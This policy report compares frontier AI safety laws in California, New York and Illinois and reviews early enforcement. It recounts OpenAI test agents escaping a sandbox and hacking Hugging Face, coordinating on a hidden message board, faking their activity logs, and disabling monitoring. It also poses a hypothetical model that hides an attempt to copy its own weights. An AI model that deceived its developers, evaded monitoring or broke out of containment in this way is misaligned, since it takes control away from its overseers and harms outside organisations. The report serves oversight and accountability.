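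**Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. These reports are also exempt from the public records law, but from January 1, 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information from them.

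**False statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban can apply to statements outside official filings, such as a blog post or an interview. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

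**Whistleblowers.** The special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but journalists are not on the list. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

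A company may not retaliate against such an employee or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The court can also award the employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

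**Penalties.** A large frontier developer faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

California's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but it faces no civil penalty under this clause if it fails to report one. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same limit. The limit is hard to justify for incident reports, which take little effort to write and may concern deaths.

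### What differs in New York

New York's legislature first passed a different kind of law. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed on changes with lawmakers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the original text with one that closely resembles SB 53.

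The new version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that waits for a full investigation could miss the deadline.

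In New York, reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The legislature gave this office a general power to make rules and invited it to consider further reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. New York's requirements could therefore become more demanding without another vote by the legislature. California gave its emergency office no comparable power. Under New York's law, developers also need the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than a quarterly one, whereas California lets them choose the schedule.

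A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners, and the company must renew it every two years. Large developers also share the running costs of the office that receives the statements. Missing or false statements can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. The text gives the office no power to reject a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, so this is a register, which is much weaker than a licensing system.

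New York's law also differs from California's in smaller ways. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York law has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

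### What differs in Illinois

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026) gives that date, citing the governor's own announcement, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state does not require a framework and an audit from large developers until January 1, 2028.

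The audit is the main addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it works as follows:

1. Each year, a large developer hires an outside auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
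2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor work on its premises or take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

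The audit covers the section of the Act on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor has to examine it only as far as the developer's own framework covers incidents. This is unfortunate, because an outsider with access to a company's records could discover its failure to report an incident.

Critics doubted that the state could define a competent auditor. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said during the debate that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing the job, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Lawmakers then added qualifications for auditors and confidentiality rules, but TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes fierce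 industry lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours, but to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers compare companies. The whistleblower section resembles California's but lacks its special burden of proof. The table shows the main differences.

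| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
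| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### California's new laws on auditors

Few people are yet qualified to do the audits Illinois will require. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. California's SB 53 requires no audit, but the state is trying to build up the profession, and Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject on September 9, 2026.

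California's SB 813, as enacted, lets the state designate auditors who have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how organisations can apply, how it will judge their expertise and independence, and when it will suspend or remove them. An organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety.

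Developers do not have to use these organisations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. If a developer pays for an audit under the agency's standards and someone later sues over harm caused by its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can use the audit to show a jury that it took care, but the audit does not protect it from liability.

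The other law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

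Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028. California's criteria are due that same month, and the registry does not have to open until a year later, so the first auditors will probably have to prove their competence without either credential.

Financial independence is harder to secure, because testing a frontier model thoroughly can take an enormous amount of computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about $400,000 in usage credits investigating an OpenAI incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Illinois's ban on financial interests does not mention free credits, but an auditor that needs them depends on the goodwill of the company it is checking.

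### One developer in three states

Suppose a developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has staff working on its models in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Its best model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the threshold of 10^26. On March 1, 2027, it begins another month of training that will add 4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. At a steady pace, the model passes the threshold in the middle of the month.

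California and New York treat the company as a frontier developer from March 1 because it already intends to pass the threshold. Illinois's definition does not include intent, so the company might argue that its duties there begin two weeks later. The company is a large developer in all three states because of its 2026 revenue.

On April 1, its engineers start using the model to write code. No transparency report is due, because the company has not made the model available to outsiders. At 9 a.m. on June 10, the engineers discover that the model falsified its activity logs during ordinary work, not a test, hiding an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server. The company concludes that the deception shows a materially increased risk of the model evading control. It releases a corrected version to the public on September 1.

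| Date | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Publish a framework; tell safety staff about their rights; open an anonymous reporting channel | Publish a framework; file a disclosure statement; pay a share of the office's costs | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; tell safety staff about their rights; open an anonymous reporting channel |
| June 10 | Report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by June 25 | Report it to the financial services office by 9 a.m. on June 13 | Report it to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General by 9 a.m. on June 13 |
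| June 30 | Send a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Same, to the financial services office | Same, to the emergency management agency |
| September 1 | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| January 1, 2028 | No new duty | No new duty | Publish a framework; begin yearly audits |

The summary is due on June 30 if the company reports at the end of each calendar quarter, and another would then be due on September 30. If the copied model had threatened someone's life, for example by interfering with a hospital's systems, the company would also have had to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on June 11.

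The public may hear nothing about the incident in June. The state offices keep the reports confidential, and a transparency report need not cover past incidents. The September report should mention the incident if it affected the company's risk assessment, but a summary can be brief. The company could not safely claim that its monitoring had always worked, because that would be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The incident might appear in California's and New York's annual reports in January 2028, combined with others and without the company's name. Illinois's first annual report is due a year later.

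If the company sent none of the incident reports, each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The total, up to $3 million, is 0.15% of the company's 2026 revenue. The company would owe no incident report if its engineers had discovered, instead of the model's deception, that people had stolen the weights and nobody had yet been hurt.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

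The developer in this example could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk, specifies a safety test or lets an official stop a release. The laws mostly require a company to publish its own plan and follow it. The Attorney General can sue if the plan promises two rounds of outside testing before release and the company carries out only one, but can't sue over a lack of outside testing if the plan never promised any.

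One reason for this choice is that nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a frontier model is safe. If a legislature required today's best test, that test might be obsolete within a year or two, whereas a company can revise its own plan as soon as it learns something. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to securities law, which requires companies to disclose the facts and lets investors, rather than the government, decide which shares are good investments.

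Developers' existing practices are also a good argument for the laws. California's legislators found that the major companies had published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company can easily drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. The new laws require a company to follow its framework while it is in force and to give reasons for any material change, which adds little burden for a company that already intended to do what it published. The approach was also politically achievable. SB 53 passed the California Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to Plural's *SB 53* (2025). The governor, who had vetoed a much stricter bill, signed it.

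A company can reduce its risk of a breach by promising less. A lawyer advising a cautious client would probably recommend general language about "appropriate" testing over a precise commitment, because a prosecutor can easily prove that a company missed a precise target. New York's requirement for detail helps a little, but no state requires the detailed commitments to be ambitious.

Companies can also change their plans just before a release. A developer that finds its new model too dangerous under its own thresholds could raise the thresholds, release the model the next day and publish its justification up to 30 days later. It would have to describe its risk assessments in the transparency report when it released the model, so a careful reader might notice something odd. But the model would already be available, and if the company had published the weights, it could not take them back.

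Securities law is an imperfect comparison for two reasons. Investors who dislike a prospectus can refuse to buy the shares, but most of the people at risk from a frontier model are not the developer's customers, so they cannot avoid harms such as an engineered disease by refusing to use the model. Investors can also compare companies because their accounts follow common rules, whereas two frontier developers can set quite different thresholds for a dangerous capability.

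Illinois's audits address only part of this. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan and the Act's other requirements, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the purpose is to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that follows a poor plan could get a clean report. Still, the audit should make false claims of compliance riskier, and it gives outsiders better evidence than the company's word.

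A legislature could require more of developers without choosing a specific test. The bill New York lawmakers passed in 2025 also required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI explained in a defence of the bill that it applied to developers spending at least $100 million on training and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those that did not comply. Courts already judge doctors and carmakers by what was reasonable in the circumstances, and that standard rises as knowledge improves.

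Developers could fairly object that they would not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, and Hochul's complaint about specificity raises a similar concern. But published frameworks would reduce this uncertainty, because a judge could compare one company's precautions with those of its competitors. A self-written plan backed by a general duty of reasonable care would probably be better than either alone. The laws leave some room to adopt this combination, since New York's office and Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend changes to their statutes in their annual reports. The first reports are due on January 1, 2028, in New York and January 1, 2029, in Illinois.

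## What disclosure has revealed and how it has been enforced

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force, so only it has a record to examine. In its first eleven months, large developers published safety frameworks and transparency reports. But the public learned of the year's best-known safety failure, in which OpenAI models under test broke into the company Hugging Face, from the two companies themselves. A state official said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state apparently relied on older and more general laws.

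### What the companies published

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks and expanded them as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI and regularly grades the leading companies, concluded that the expanded frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

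The Future of Life Institute published the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Meta and xAI had taken "meaningful steps" towards structured frameworks, but these were limited in scope and hard to measure. The grades reflect the institute's view of what a good plan contains, so they are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

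Some commitments have weakened even though the documents have grown longer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the summer index, which covered nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 may have contributed, because a promise to pause is riskier once the Attorney General can enforce it. Competition is at least as likely an explanation, since a company that pauses alone falls behind. The law allows such changes if the company explains them publicly.

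Most of what SB 53 requires was already common practice among the leading developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' voluntary policies, all of which included plans to test models for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

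SB 53 prompted some new documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with it, separate from the company's existing safety policy. The fuller frameworks from Meta and xAI are harder to attribute to California, because the European Union was asking for similar documents. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, a developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits it to giving European officials a framework. Unlike the EU code, SB 53 requires developers to make their frameworks public.

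### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, with a safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI thinks a model at that level could make serious cyberattacks easier.

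Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating, to prevent it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

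OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

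Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument about OpenAI's conduct. When a company resolves an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, it comes close to changing the rule, and SB 53 requires a new version of the framework for any material change. But a lawsuit would have been harder to win, because OpenAI could have told a judge that it followed a reasonable reading of its own document and published that reading with the model.

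The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release had followed by early December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had warned that the law was unclear about what counts as a violation of a company's framework. Courts have still not settled the question.

The episode also showed how outsiders can use the law. The Midas Project could argue that a discrepancy between two public documents was illegal, whereas a year earlier it could only have complained about a broken promise. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would depend on this kind of scrutiny. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers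 and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so it could see the models' full ability. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages.

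The models escaped in several steps, by OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts:

1. They found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and exploited it.
2. They gained wider permissions and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.
4. They entered its systems using stolen credentials and flaws in its software for processing datasets. One flaw exposed private files, and another let the models run their own code on a working server.

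Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the models took between July 9 and 13, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

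Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but it had no comparable public disclosure rule for a company whose AI did the hacking.

The most detailed independent account came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents, separate running copies of OpenAI's models, had discovered a hidden message board. About 700 joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their own activity logs.

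### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. Only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their own developer, could apply.

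Shortly after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that provision in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each part uncertain. They wrote before the METR and Redwood report supplied important evidence about deception.

| What the provision requires | How the evidence fits |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unclear in July; much stronger after investigators found hidden messages and faked logs |
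| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Probably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not set out to provoke deception |
| The behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed, because the damage was small but hundreds of agents had attacked a real company without instructions |

The law's exclusion covers only tests meant to bring out the deceptive behaviour, so KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad.

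The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The attack did far too little damage to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but the test is whether an incident shows an increased risk, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". Together with the evidence about the logs, this makes a reasonable case that OpenAI should have filed a report. Snow gave his view more than two weeks before OpenAI published its fuller account on August 26, so he may not have had that evidence. His office later said more generally that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

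The question matters partly because developers have to answer it themselves. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may need to investigate to learn whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has grown, but incident reporting is meant to prompt such investigations. A simpler rule could require a report whenever a model escapes containment or enters someone else's systems without permission.

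The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report, because SB 53 requires only a few basic facts. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes that the vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Wiener is not a neutral judge, since he wrote the bill and is running for Congress. But SB 1047 would also have required independent audits, and an auditor might have examined OpenAI's sandbox before the models escaped from it.

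### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On September 30, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that Bonta told a business conference the same day that his office was looking "very closely" at both companies.

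On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The 31-page complaint makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
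- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

Bonta's complaint also made the investigation's findings public. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when he sued. An agent can leave its sandbox without breaking into anything, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. If both numbers are right and use the same definition, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents.

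In one alleged incident on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems, and he cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. He notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

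SB 53 seems to play little or no part in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (The Associated Press, AFP, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times) mention no claim under it. Bonta could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because California courts let plaintiffs use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes.

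He could have used it in at least two ways, by alleging false statements about catastrophic risk or by alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* that several AI safety experts said in July that the models in the attack might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's framework required it to pause their development.

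Both claims would have been hard to prove for the same reasons as the Midas Project's accusation. Bonta would have had to connect the statements to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, or show that OpenAI broke a rule it had written and interpreted itself. He probably chose the Unfair Competition Law because it lets him challenge misleading statements about safety in general.

Bonta gave up larger penalties, since SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation and his complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two companies would owe $400,000 together, about as much as OpenAI's revenue every five minutes in August. A court could reach a much higher figure by counting each misleading statement or each person misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI surrender any profits from unlawful conduct and to order safer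 testing. The testing order could matter more than the money, because SB 53 sets no standards for a developer's tests.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with the Attorney General, though Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered some of its detailed questions. The complaint about being singled out has some force, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems, but it is a weak answer to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

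No court has ruled on the allegations. The nuisance claim seems the less certain of the two. The attack on Hugging Face caused limited damage to one company, so Bonta will probably have to show that the other incidents, or the risk of worse ones, affected a considerable number of people.

### How much outside investigators could see

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the attack within limits. Their inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could describe in detail what the agents did but could not assess whether managers had ignored warnings, which is central to Bonta's case.

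Another METR inquiry shows that a developer's public documents can leave out important evidence. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

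METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone who read only the public report could therefore have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while trusting its monitoring too much. That mistake becomes more serious as models improve, because limited capability protects only temporarily. The review shows that a report can reach an accurate conclusion and still mislead readers about the reasons for it. It covers only one company, which chose to give METR access, so it cannot show whether other developers' public reports are equally flattering.

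California's SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive material, often for good reason, since examples of a monitoring system's failures could help someone evade it. But unlike Illinois's law, SB 53 does not give an outside auditor access to the unredacted documents.

### What the state office knows

The public does not know how many incident reports developers have filed in California. The reports are confidential, and Cal OES, the state's emergency office, gives no count on its page about the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office's first annual report on them is not due until 2027.

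Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the office has received no incident reports, developers may have had no qualifying incidents, or they may have decided that the incidents they had did not qualify. Officials cannot easily tell the difference without investigating.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), identifies choices that California has to make early and live with for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The first year gave evidence on the last two. OpenAI could defend itself against the Midas Project partly because its own framework was unclear. Before investigators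 had published evidence of deception, the emergency office decided that there was no duty to report the Hugging Face attack.

Singer and colleagues, like the 2025 California Report, defend disclosure as a source of evidence for later rules. Legislators may lock in bad policies if they act too early, and may expose society to serious harm if they wait too long. The Carnegie report also concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluators and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

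Its writers know the field well, but several have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome. One joined the emergency office, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California Report, joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project joined OpenAI. California will recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees.

The office may also have trouble using what it receives. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict how officials can share developers' reports on internal use. A state emergency office has limited expertise in frontier AI, and the federal government would normally take the lead if a report revealed a threat to national security. A useful warning could therefore stay with officials who are not equipped to act on it.

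### What SB 53 brought to light

The table separates what SB 53 made companies disclose from what the public learned in other ways.

| What the public learned | How it came out | Did SB 53 require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| How large developers plan to manage catastrophic risk | The companies published frameworks | Yes, though the major developers already did this voluntarily |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity risk | OpenAI published a system card | Yes, as a summary of its risk assessment, though OpenAI already published system cards |
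| The Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face and OpenAI announced it | No, according to the emergency office |
| The agents' hidden messages and faked logs | METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's permission | No |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI told the Attorney General, who sued | Apparently not |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring | METR reviewed material that Anthropic had withheld | No |

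SB 53 therefore added only modestly to public knowledge in its first year. It kept voluntary practices from lapsing and gave outsiders a legal argument when a company seemed to break its commitments. It also created the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which may be its most valuable product, but outsiders cannot judge them. The Attorney General's general powers revealed more about OpenAI's failures than SB 53's reporting rules did, and he used them only after an attack had become public.

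### Proposals to widen the reporting rules

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an agent that took over OpenAI's own systems, which might be an earlier sign of the same danger.

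Governor Newsom went further on September 18, when he ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas, such as an emergency shutdown mechanism, came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

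The recommendations appeared on November 18, two days after Bonta sued. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would widen incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. These changes would move the disclosure law much closer to direct regulation. They need the legislature's approval.

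Widening the definition of an incident is the easiest of these changes to justify, because a short confidential report takes a developer little effort. It is also urgent outside California, because New York and Illinois will start applying the same narrow definition in January. New York's new office may be able to close part of the gap through rulemaking, without waiting for legislators.

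## Where the Constitution and federal pressure limit state laws

The most serious objection to the disclosure duties that three states have enacted is that a state may not force a company to give opinions about the dangers of its own products. Objections based on interstate commerce, existing federal law and the federal government's immunity from state control are weaker. The Trump administration has raised some of these objections since December 2025, but its warnings to state legislators have so far had more effect than its legal arguments. The changes to SB 53 that California agencies proposed in November would give opponents more to challenge in court.

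### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts a government that makes people speak as well as one that silences them. A safety framework is a company's speech, so a law that makes the company publish one has to pass a constitutional test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a state dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
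- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the easiest to pass. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

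*Zauderer* was a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the lawyer to add that losing clients might still owe court costs, which was a plain fact about his service. For decades, courts usually let governments require businesses to make factual disclosures like this one.

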